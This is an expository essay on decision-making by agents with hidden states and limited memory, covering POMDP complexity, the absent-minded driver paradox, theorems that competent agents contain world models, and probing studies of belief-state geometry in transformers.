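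Planning can be hard even when there are few states. Suppose an agent acts ten times, has two actions, and receives one of two observations after each action. It has to decide what to do after 1,023 possible sequences of observations, so the number of deterministic policies has 308 digits. An agent that sees which of two states it is in has about a million policies over ten steps, but it can find the best one with 20 comparisons between actions by working backwards from the last step. When the state is hidden, each sequence can lead to a different belief about the state, so working backwards may not save much.

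Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that such problems have no efficient general solution. Planning in an MDP can be done efficiently, in time that grows only moderately with the number of states.

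In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that, with no limit on the number of steps, no program can always determine whether a POMDP has a policy that succeeds with more than a given probability. Discounting makes this less serious in practice, because an agent can get as close as it likes to the best value by planning far enough ahead and ignoring later steps. All these results concern the worst case, and many particular POMDPs are easy to solve.

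### A world that contains the agent

An embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the world it models, has a further problem. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), part of the series *Embedded Agency* by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a fully detailed model of the world would include the agent. The agent's model of itself would then have to be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else. The agent therefore can't hold an exact model of its world in any straightforward way, let alone one for every way the world might be.

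The truth may therefore lie outside every hypothesis the agent can consider, in which case careful updating does not guarantee good beliefs. Suppose the agent with two doors and a clue can check each clue afterwards, but considers only two possibilities, that clues are right 80% of the time or that they are right 20% of the time. In fact they are right half the time, whichever door hides the prize. Each correct clue multiplies the odds in favour of "80%" by four, and each wrong one divides them by four. After 100 clues, it is quite ordinary for one kind to outnumber the other by ten, which makes the agent more than a million times as confident in one false hypothesis as in the other. If the agent continues, the lead will eventually reverse, and it will become just as confident in the other hypothesis.

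*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of an agent inside its world. The worlds it considers have infinitely many cells, which all follow the same local rule, and can carry out any computation. One example is Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours on an infinite grid. An agent is a finite part of this world, with inputs, outputs and an internal state. If the inputs include everything outside the agent that can affect its internal state over some fixed number of steps, the agent's situation is equivalent to a POMDP with infinitely many states.

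Because the agent has only finitely many internal states, it can't produce every pattern of behaviour, however large we make it. This result shows only that such an agent can't track its whole world. It may still do well at any particular task. For example, the best policy may be to always open the left door, which a very small program can do.

### What a bounded agent keeps

A practical agent can't reread an ever-growing history before each action. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, describe what it keeps instead as an agent state, which it updates after each step:

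$$X_{t+1} = f(X_t, A_t, O_{t+1}, U_{t+1}).$$

Here $X_t$ is the old agent state, $A_t$ the latest action, $O_{t+1}$ the new observation and $U_{t+1}$ any random numbers the program uses. The agent state holds a summary of the current situation, what the agent has learned about how the environment works, and internal information such as a clock reading.

Choosing the summary is part of designing the agent. In an example from Van Roy's *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent runs a service station and remembers only the length of the queue, although past waiting times may affect how many customers come. If the next summary depends only on the current one and the action, the agent faces an MDP. Most shorter summaries don't meet this condition, but the full history always does, because the next history is the old one with the latest step added.

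An agent can act optimally using a summary of the past that is too coarse to predict what comes next. In a version of the service station that Dong and colleagues simulate, there is at most one customer at a time, and each pays a dollar on arrival. Fast service costs 50 cents per step and slow service costs nothing, but new arrivals depend on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. The agent records only whether a customer is present, which isn't enough to predict arrivals. Yet the best policy is to use fast service at every step, which earns 50 cents per step and requires no memory. A learning agent with this summary gradually discovered the value of fast service. Two simpler agents stayed with slow service. One assumed that arrivals would continue at the same rate, and the other tested only small increases in fast service, which hardly change the longest service time among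 twelve customers.

Dong and colleagues measure what a summary loses by its *distortion*. Let $\phi(h)$ be the summary that the agent has after history $h$, and let $Q_*(h,a)$ be the most discounted reward it could expect after $h$ if it took action $a$ next. The distortion is

$$\Delta = \max_{x,a}\left(\sup_{h:\,\phi(h)=x} Q_*(h,a) \;-\; \inf_{h:\,\phi(h)=x} Q_*(h,a)\right).$$

Distortion is the largest difference in the value of one action between two histories that the agent confuses. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the agent sees a clue that is right 80% of the time but then forgets it. Opening the left door is worth 0.8 if the clue pointed left and 0.2 if it pointed right, so the distortion is 0.6. Forgetting the clue lowers the agent's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5.

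Another approach relaxes the conditions under which a summary can replace the belief state. Jayakumar Subramanian, Aditya Mahajan and colleagues allow small errors in the summary's predictions and call such a summary an approximate information state. An agent that plans with it can lose reward in proportion to the errors, multiplied by a factor that grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that factor is about 100, so the guarantee is weak for an agent that plans far ahead, even if the summary is good.

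### Remembering a fixed number of bits

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, work out what an agent should remember if it can keep only so much. A hidden quantity drifts over time, and the agent receives noisy measurements and tries to estimate the current value. It knows exactly how the quantity moves and how noisy the measurements are. The agent state $S_t$ may carry at most $B$ bits of information about the history $H_t$:

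$$I(S_t; H_t) \le B.$$

With no limit, the best method is the Kalman filter, a standard way of updating an exact belief about a quantity of this kind. With the limit, an optimal agent shrinks the filter's estimate towards the average and adds random noise to it. For a single hidden quantity, the memory limit adds an expected squared error of

$$\lambda \cdot 4^{-B},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the filter's estimate. Each extra bit cuts the added error to a quarter. If there are several hidden quantities and the agent doesn't have to build its memory step by step, the best solution gives more bits to the quantities whose estimates vary most. It may give none at all to some of the others, so the agent forgets everything it learned about them.

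Two copies of this agent with the same history can make different predictions, although neither has made a mistake. The noise arises partly because Wen and colleagues limit the average amount of information. An agent with a fixed number of memory cells could instead round its estimate, and would then give the same answer after histories that call for slightly different ones.

### Agents that never finish learning

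According to the *big world hypothesis* of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent couldn't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarises a talk in which Javed presented this idea. The main practical lesson supporters of the hypothesis draw is that an agent that can't store everything may do best to keep relearning what matters at the moment. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) likewise argue for continual learning because a small agent can't store all the information in a much bigger world.

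Lewandowski and colleagues prove a version of this for an objective they call interactivity. They measure the complexity $K$ of a piece of behaviour by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Interactivity is the amount by which knowing the past simplifies the future:

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}).$$

This quantity is high when future behaviour is complicated in itself but easy to predict from what came before. In practice, the agent compares the errors of a frozen predictor with those of one that keeps learning, and looks for behaviour that makes the difference large. An agent that maximises this quantity does worse if it stops learning, and its capacity limits how well it can do.

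The result depends heavily on the objective. Once the predictor stops learning, the two sets of errors are the same, so the score is zero by definition. This tells us little about an agent that only seeks a reward. In the accompanying experiments, the agent saw only its own actions. Deep linear networks maintained their scores, and larger ones scored higher, while a standard nonlinear network's score collapsed. These tests were artificial and had no external task.

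Continual learning complicates coherence tests. An agent that keeps adjusting its policy may go left at a junction on Monday and right on Tuesday, though the junction looks the same. An onlooker who treats the observation as the state will record a reversed preference. If the state also includes what the agent has learned, the reversal disappears, but like other additions to the state, this makes repeated situations rarer.

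### When different states look the same

Limited memory can also make random policies better than deterministic ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* gives an example with three states. The first two look the same and the third is the goal. To get from the first state to the goal, the agent has to use both of its actions, $a$ and $b$. A deterministic policy that reacts only to the latest observation takes the same action in both of the first two states, so it never reaches the goal. An agent that picks an action at random at each step reaches the goal with probability 1.

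Suppose that $a$ leads from the first state to the second, $b$ leads from the second to the goal, and the wrong action does nothing. An agent that remembers its last action needs two steps. An agent that tosses a fair coin each time needs four on average. If it chooses $a$ with probability $q$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{1-q},$$

which is lowest at $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and rises to about 11 steps at $q = 0.9$.

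The agent has to toss the coin again at every step. If it tossed once at the start and then always took the chosen action, it would never arrive. An agent with full memory never needs to randomise to improve its results, because a random choice among complete policies only averages their results, and the best of them does at least as well. Here both deterministic memoryless policies have a success rate of zero, but tossing again at each step succeeds, so a memoryless agent's success rate is not linear in its action probabilities. The geometric proof that every undominated policy is optimal for some belief needs this linearity. The proof obtains it by letting the agent randomise between complete policies at the start, which requires the agent to remember the result.

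In 1994, Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed that the best random memoryless policy can beat the best deterministic one by any margin, and can also fall short by any margin of what an agent could get if it saw the state. Both gaps appear in a world with two states that look the same to the agent. In one state, action $a$ earns 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while action $b$ loses 1 and leaves it where it is. In the other state, the effects of $a$ and $b$ are swapped. A deterministic memoryless policy earns at most one reward before it gets stuck and loses 1 at every step. Choosing by a fair coin flip averages zero, and an agent that alternates between the actions can earn 1 every time. Multiplying all the rewards by a large enough number makes both gaps as wide as one likes.

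They also found that a memoryless policy may have to do worse from one observation to do better from another. In an MDP, at least one policy is best from every state, and the toy theorem's definition of an optimal policy relies on this. A memoryless agent may have no policy that meets that definition.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known example of how forgetting affects a plan. A driver heading home can take either of two exits. The first leads to a bad neighbourhood, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If she passes both, she spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed another. She knows all this when she sets out.

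If she considers only definite plans, she plans to continue, because always continuing gives 1 and always exiting gives 0. When she reaches an exit, she reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth $\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = 2$, more than 1. She now wants to abandon her plan, although her preferences haven't changed and she always knew that she would reach an exit.

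She can do better by randomising. If she continues with probability $p$ at each exit, her expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = \tfrac23$, where it equals $\tfrac43$. With full memory she could continue once, then exit, and get 4.

The conflict seems to return when she reaches an exit. On this plan she always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three. So she believes that she is at the first exit with probability $\tfrac35$ and at the second with probability $\tfrac25$. If she now reconsiders what probability $q$ to use from here on, the expected payoff is

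$$\tfrac35\,(4q - 3q^2) + \tfrac25\,(4 - 3q),$$

which is highest at $q = \tfrac13$. By this calculation, changing the plan raises her expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But if she had set out with $p = \tfrac13$, she would have expected only 1.

The change would also alter the belief that led her to make it. With $p = \tfrac13$, she would believe that she was at the first exit with probability $\tfrac34$, and the same calculation would give $\tfrac12$. In general it gives $(4-3p)/6$, which equals $p$ only at $p = \tfrac49$. That plan is worth about 1.19 from the start, so a driver who settled on it would be worse off than one who kept to $\tfrac23$.

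Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the two stages differ, but that this creates no paradox or inconsistency. When the driver reaches an exit, she controls only what she does there. If it is the first exit, she can't decide now what she will do at the second. She should take her behaviour at the other exit as given and choose the better action at this one.

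| With $p = \tfrac23$ at the other exit | If this is the first exit | If this is the second exit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The two actions are equally good, so she has no reason to depart from the plan. For any other plan, the advantage of continuing has the same sign as $4 - 6p$, which is also the slope of the original payoff $4p - 3p^2$. So continuing is better at an exit exactly when a slightly higher $p$ would have been better at the start. *The Forgetful Passenger* repeats the general conclusion that the best decision when planning is also the best when acting.

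This answers the charge that the driver's preferences conflict over time. Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation assumes she controls two decisions at once, which would require her to coordinate with a later self who won't remember the change. Aumann and colleagues' version fits her actual abilities better. It also removes the apparent gain of 0.2, which depends on her using the new probability at both exits while keeping the belief that came from the old one.

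### The best plan can fail the Bellman check

In an MDP, checking one decision at a time is enough. Van Roy shows that the total a policy loses, compared with the best policy, is the sum of what it loses on each action:

$$V_*(s) - V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(V_*(s_t) - Q_*(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

$V_*$ is the best achievable value, $V_\pi$ is the value of the policy, and $Q_*(s,a)$ is the best value achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. None of the losses can be negative, so a policy is optimal if and only if it never takes an inferior action in any state it reaches.

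The driver's best plan fails this check if the states are full histories, because the check then counts losses that she could avoid only with information she doesn't have. Taking the first exit loses 4, and continuing past the second loses 3. Her expected loss is $\tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac23 \times 3 = \tfrac83$, which is the difference between 4 and $\tfrac43$.

An onlooker might instead treat "at an exit" as a single state, because that's all the driver can see. Suppose the onlooker records many trips on which she continues with probability $\tfrac23$. When she exits, she gets 4 two times in five, an average of 1.6. When she continues, she comes to another exit three times in five and otherwise ends up at the motel. If $V$ is the value of being at an exit, the Bellman equation is

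$$V = \max\{1.6,\; 0.6V + 0.4\}.$$

The solution is $V = 1.6$, and continuing is worth only 1.36, so by this check she should exit every time. That would give her 0, the worst possible result. The check is wrong because it uses a single value for both exits. If she continues and reaches another exit, it must be the second, where her plan is worth 2 instead of 1.6.

Aumann and colleagues' check approves the best plan, but it can also approve bad ones. With the payoffs changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, always continuing gives 2 and always exiting gives 1. A driver who always exits knows, when she reaches an exit, that it is the first, and she expects to exit at the second if she gets there. Continuing would therefore give her 0, so she exits. Each decision is right given the other, so the check approves this plan even though it earns half as much as always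 continuing. In an MDP, a policy that passed the Bellman check everywhere couldn't have this problem, because the agent could plan the second decision separately from the first.

### If the loss is small

A defender of the theorems could reply that the results don't require perfect agents. The approximate toy theorem covers a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best final utility from every state, so an agent that loses little utility because of its limited memory should still be approximately coherent.

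Dong and colleagues provide some support for this. They prove that their learning agent's average reward ends up within $4\Delta$ of the best that any policy could achieve, in any environment where the long-run average reward of the best policy based on the agent's summary settles within a finite time. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the environment. They also show that in some environments no policy based on the summary can come within less than $\Delta$ of the best, so the bound can't be improved much.

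But rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so a distortion of a quarter or more makes the bound useless. The driver's loss is not small either. Her best plan gives up $\tfrac83$ when the outcomes differ by at most 4, and a theorem with an $\varepsilon$ that large hardly constrains her.

A low average loss also isn't enough for the toy theorem, which requires a small loss from every state. Van Roy's sum weights each mistake by how often it occurs, so a loss of 1 in a situation that arises once in a thousand trials adds only 0.001 to the average loss. Someone observing the agent in that situation could still see it give up everything it was supposed to want.

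An onlooker also cannot work out $\varepsilon$ from the size of the agent's memory. With the same summary, some standard planning methods can lose about $\tau\Delta$, where $\tau$ measures how long the average reward of the best policy based on that summary takes to settle. If $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 50$, such a method could lose 0.5 in average reward, while Dong and colleagues' agent would lose at most 0.04. The reply therefore works for agents that confuse only situations in which they should do nearly the same thing, and that use their summaries well. Whether a particular agent meets both conditions has to be established separately.

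### Choosing among programs

A more radical reply changes what has to be coherent. In the mid-1990s Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging an agent by its program. Wen and colleagues describe their own work as close in spirit to this, since both treat the design of a bounded agent as optimisation under constraints. Let $L_M$ be the set of programs that can run on machine $M$. A program is *bounded optimal* for environment $E$ and utility function $U$ if it is

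$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(\mathrm{Agent}(l,M),\, E,\, U),$$

where $V$ is the expected utility of running the program on that machine in that environment. No individual action has to be the best one in its situation, as long as no other feasible program would do better overall.

This approach works well for the driver. Her feasible programs are the values of $p$, and the best is $\tfrac23$. Each program leads to a lottery over the three outcomes, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to the choice among programs without requiring a value for "at an exit".

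It even lets an onlooker learn more about her utilities than the toy theorem would. Suppose we know that she can't tell the exits apart and see that she continues with a probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. If this is optimal and she isn't indifferent between all three outcomes, she must like the second exit best. If we set the first exit at 0 and the second at 4, the motel must be worth

$$4 - \frac{2}{p}.$$

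Continuing two times in three implies a value of 1, and continuing one time in three implies a value of −2. Her forgetfulness creates lotteries, so we can infer from her odds how far apart the outcomes are in value as well as how she ranks them. If we didn't know about her memory, we might have taken the same random behaviour as a sign that she didn't care.

But every value of $p$ fits some set of utilities, so her behaviour on this road can't show that she is incoherent. We would need to see her make a choice somewhere else. If she drove past a clearly marked second exit to the motel, she would be choosing the motel over home, and no utilities with a strict preference would fit both choices.

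The observer also has to fix the agent's limits before assessing its behaviour. A program is trivially optimal if it is the only feasible one, so an observer who can choose the limits freely can make any behaviour count as optimal. This is much like Shah's objection, which concerns the freedom to choose the utility function. Engineers can measure a computer's memory, but we usually have to infer the limits of a person or an animal from behaviour, and the same mistake could come from a poor memory or from not caring about the result.

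The process that produces an agent's program may not find the best one. Suppose the driver whose payoffs are 1, 0 and 2 learns by making small changes to $p$ and keeping those that help. Her expected payoff is $1 - p + 2p^2$, which falls until $p = \tfrac14$ and then rises. If she starts at $p = 0.2$, she ends up always exiting, with a payoff of 1, whereas starting at $p = 0.3$ would lead her to never exit and get 2.

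## Whether competent agents must model the hidden world

An agent with limited memory can't keep track of everything it doesn't see, but it may still need to know how its world works to do well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent doesn't need this knowledge, because the world is its own best model and it can simply react to what it senses. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent must have a world model, meaning an approximation of the transition probabilities, if it sees the whole state and succeeds at enough different goals.

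### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The theorem concerns a goal-conditioned policy, which maps a history and a goal to an action. The world is an MDP without rewards, with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a list of things to bring about in order, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher". It can also offer a choice between several lists. Its depth $n$ is the length of the longest list. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent satisfies

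$$\Pr(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta) \times \Pr(\text{success of the best possible agent}).$$

If $\delta = 0.1$, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as any agent could. This assumes only that the agent is competent, and its preferences don't have to satisfy any axioms.

Suppose a lever opens a hatch with probability $p$ each time the agent pulls it. An outsider who doesn't know $p$ can find it by setting the agent an either-or goal:

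- ring a bell, then pull the lever ten times and have the hatch open at most $r$ times; or
- blow a whistle, then pull the lever ten times and have the hatch open more than $r$ times.

The bell and the whistle only reveal which option the agent has chosen. If $p = 0.7$, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, so for $r = 6$ an optimal agent blows the whistle. The chance of at most seven is 0.62, so for $r = 7$ it rings the bell. The outsider can work out from this switch alone that $p$ is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without seeing the agent pull the lever. The same method works for any state, action and next state.

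For an agent that is near-optimal up to depth $n$, the error in the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, the error is at most 0.075. For any $\delta$ below 1, the bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so even an agent that often fails must know its world well if it maintains the same relative success rate on very long goals. The bound is less informative for rare events. If $P = 0.001$, with the same $\delta$ and $n$, it is about 0.005, which is larger than $P$ itself, so the agent may not know whether the event is possible.

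The theorem has no useful implications for an agent that pursues only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the outcome it wants, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can bound the transition probabilities from its choices.

They also tested the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumption. In a random world with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The recovered models still had low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

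Unlike the representation theorems, this result requires the agent to succeed in the actual world, so the recovered probabilities are close to the true ones. Savage's theorem can assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts purely at random, so we can't infer from them what the agent has learned. However, this result also requires the outsider to know what the agent is trying to do, which is easy only because the outsider sets the goal.

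The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, because "contains a world model" means only that the information is there. A gigantic table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, since someone could work out the transition probabilities from the table.

For bounded agents, the theorem's contrapositive is perhaps its most informative form. If an agent's memory is too small to hold the transition probabilities of a factory with 30 valves, even in compressed form, the agent can't be near-optimal on all these goals. It may still run the factory well, because that requires success at far fewer goals.

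### When the state is hidden

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the state and never randomises. Santiago Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* removes both assumptions, starting with the second.

An agent that chooses between the bell and the whistle by tossing a fair coin succeeds half the time, whatever $r$ is, because the two options' chances of success add up to 1. The best agent's chance of success is at most 1, so the coin-tosser always does at least half as well. It therefore meets the standard for $\delta = \tfrac12$ without knowing anything about the lever. This is why the proof requires $\delta$ to be below ½.

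Below that limit, the agent has to favour the likelier option whenever its chance exceeds

$$\frac12 + \frac{\delta}{2(1-\delta)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.2$ the threshold is 0.625. In the lever example, the agent must still favour the whistle when $r = 6$ and the bell when $r = 8$. When $r = 7$ the bell option has a chance of 0.62, just under the threshold, so the agent may favour either. The outsider now needs to know the odds with which the agent chooses its first action, and may place the switch one step too late.

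The new bound for $n$ trials is

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac1n, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, this gives about 0.079. Because $n$ now counts trials, and 100 trials require goals of depth 201, the comparable value from the original formula is about 0.053, not the earlier 0.075.

The same argument extends to hidden states. Suppose the agent is blindfolded and wanders at random after its first action. Because it can get from anywhere to anywhere and has no deadline, it will eventually reach the lever and pull it ten times. The hatch opens with probability $p$ on each pull, however the agent got there, so the agent is as likely to succeed as one that sees everything and walks straight to the lever. Only the first decision matters, and it depends only on $p$ and $r$. The outsider can therefore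 infer $p$ from that decision as before.

The goals in these proofs are unwieldy. "Exactly 50 openings in 100 pulls" can be met by any of about $10^{29}$ sequences. Cifuentes shows that for deterministic agents, goals with only two such sequences are enough. For example, an outsider could ask whether the agent would rather try for three openings in a row or for one failure. If $p = 0.7$, the chances are 0.343 and 0.3, so it tries for the openings. With four openings in a row, the chance drops to 0.24, so it tries for the failure. These two choices show that $p$ is between 0.68 and 0.72. An agent therefore needs to be good at far fewer goals than Richens and colleagues assumed, and the error falls faster, roughly as $(\log n)/n$.

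### Goals the agent cannot check

The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes finds somewhat counterintuitive. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states. The blindfolded agent can achieve its goal without ever knowing it, and someone else has to count the openings. Bowling and colleagues would call these objective goals, like those of an owner who can see the dust that the robot can't.

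The conclusion can fail if goals refer only to observations. Suppose every state produces the same observation. Then every policy is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody can recover those probabilities from an optimal agent. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities one could recover in less extreme cases.

Wandering at random is also optimal only because the agent has unlimited time. With a penalty for delay, an agent would want to find the lever quickly, and its first choice might depend on how long each option takes as well as on $p$. Cifuentes warns that a time penalty might make the result false. Since real agents nearly always lose something by delay, this seems to me the most serious limit on where the theorem applies in practice.

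### Knowing the rules and knowing where one is

The blindfolded agent knows that the lever works 70% of the time, but it doesn't know where it is standing. It knows how the world changes without knowing the world's present state.

A coherence test based on belief states needs knowledge of both the transition probabilities and the observation probabilities, but the theorem covers only the transition probabilities. The observation probabilities cancel out of the proof because the wandering agent ignores what it observes. An agent could therefore do perfectly on every goal in the proof without being able to interpret its own sensors.

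Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, come closer to the missing part. They assume that an outsider can return the agent to the start of an episode, recreate a given history, and question the agent from there repeatedly. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must then implicitly encode a model that predicts its observations. The outsider can also accept any history that leads to nearly the same belief, which adds only a small error and requires exponentially fewer samples. The result is consistent with Cifuentes's warning, because an agent can predict its observations without knowing the hidden states in a world where everything looks the same.

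### Belief states inside trained networks

Researchers can also look for beliefs directly inside a neural network. They usually start with a hidden Markov model, which is like a POMDP without actions. Its hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol at each step. Because the researchers built the process, they can calculate the correct belief after any sequence of symbols. They then test whether a linear formula can recover that belief from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

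Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by processes with hidden states. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about which state it is in form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional activation space that closely reproduced this fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, it collapsed to a point.

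In Mess3, a network would produce the same picture whether it encoded beliefs about the hidden state or only the probabilities of the next symbol. A second process distinguishes these possibilities. It emits two random bits, then a third that depends on whether the first two match. Many of its 36 possible beliefs imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). Although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol, it had kept information needed to predict later ones.

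The belief that such a probe finds may not be about the hidden states the researchers had in mind, since infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same symbols. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) illustrates this with processes whose compact descriptions use the mathematics of quantum states, or a generalisation of it, instead of probabilities over hidden states. The networks' activations preserved the geometry of those compact descriptions but matched beliefs from ordinary Markov approximations very badly. The networks seem to encode whatever the past reveals about future symbols, so a hidden difference that never affects any symbol would not appear in their activations.

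### From small processes to language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, without training them further. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models had to infer the process and its current state from the sequence alone. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

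Those figures partly overstate the case, because for most of the processes, activations from sequences with little or no long-range structure also gave surprisingly high scores. Better evidence is that in two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-letter probabilities could explain, and the size of the surplus closely followed the theory's predictions.

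Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief. The model's predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied, whereas inserting a random belief had no such effect. This suggests that the models use the representation. But a belief includes the odds for the next letter, and that part alone might have caused the shift. Whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions is unresolved. The models also seem to use less information than they encode. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as accurately as a method that remembers only the last three to five letters, even though its activations held enough information to do better.

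All these processes have a handful of hidden states, and the researchers chose them partly for their distinctive geometry. Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that a full belief for natural language would have more dimensions than the network's activations, so any representation has to be compressed. Nobody can calculate the correct belief for ordinary text, so there is nothing to compare a probe's output against.

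*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studied one way a network might compress a belief. The experiment combined five independent three-dimensional processes into one stream of symbols. A joint belief about all five varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only $5 \times 2 = 10$. The trained network used about 11 dimensions, and larger networks with room for the joint belief also kept the parts separate.

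Shai and colleagues (2026) then replaced some symbols with random ones, which links the beliefs about the five processes, so keeping those beliefs separate loses information. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions early in training. With heavier noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. If large models do the same, they may treat parts of the world as independent when they aren't, which would make their beliefs systematically wrong. The researchers consider it plausible that the tendency extends to larger models, but they tested only small ones. In their processes, each separate belief also corresponds exactly to a next-symbol prediction, so the experiment shows how the networks arrange information but not that they predict further ahead.

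### Networks that act

Unlike a network that predicts symbols, an agent in a POMDP influences what comes next. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) studied networks with memory that learned the value of actions from their histories. During training, their memories came to carry more information about the correct belief over task-relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. Agents whose memories carried more information about the belief also earned more reward. One would expect a bounded agent that does well to model the hidden world selectively in this way.

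An agent may not need a complex memory to keep its belief up to date. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, construct a simple linear memory that reproduces the belief exactly, in logarithmic form, when the hidden state changes deterministically. The result extends to worlds that respond to the agent's actions, but it doesn't show that training would make such a memory hold a belief.

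An accurate belief isn't always the most useful thing to give an agent, either. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares ways of summarising a belief for an agent across eight tasks. A separate program supplies the belief as a set of possible states. Summaries that preserved enough detail to reconstruct the belief accurately did not necessarily lead to good decisions. Training the summary in advance to capture what mattered for the task helped a great deal in some cases, but could do harm if it discarded uncertainty the agent needed to decide when to gather information. In the two-door problem, for example, an agent given only the likelier door would know which one to open, but not whether it should look first.

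## Whether choices separate beliefs from desires

Researchers with access to a network's activations can look for its beliefs there. An observer who sees only behaviour has to infer beliefs from choices, which also depend on what the agent wants.

In the hidden two-door problem with no clue, an agent that always opens the left door may want the prize and believe that it is on the left with probability 0.6. Or it may want the empty room and believe that the prize is on the left with probability 0.4. If the outcome it wants has utility 1 and the other has utility 0, opening left has an expected utility 0.2 higher than opening right in both cases, because the reversed belief and the reversed desire cancel out.

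This ambiguity is easy to remove by offering the agent a choice between the prize and an empty room, with no doors involved. Its choice shows which it wants, and its choice of door then shows which side it thinks is more likely. There is also a second kind of ambiguity that no such offer can remove.

### The same choices from different beliefs

Let $p(s)$ be the agent's probability for state $s$, and let $u(x,s)$ be the utility of getting outcome $x$ in that state. An option $f$ that gives outcome $f(s)$ in state $s$ has expected utility

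$$EU(f) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s),s).$$

Now choose any positive number $c(s)$ for each state. Multiply the state's probability by it and divide the state's utilities by it:

$$q(s) = \frac{c(s)\,p(s)}{C}, \qquad v(x,s) = \frac{u(x,s)}{c(s)}, \qquad C = \sum_s c(s)\,p(s).$$

Dividing by $C$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The two changes cancel in each state, so every option's expected utility is divided by $C$. An agent with beliefs $q$ and utilities $v$ therefore ranks all options as the original agent does.

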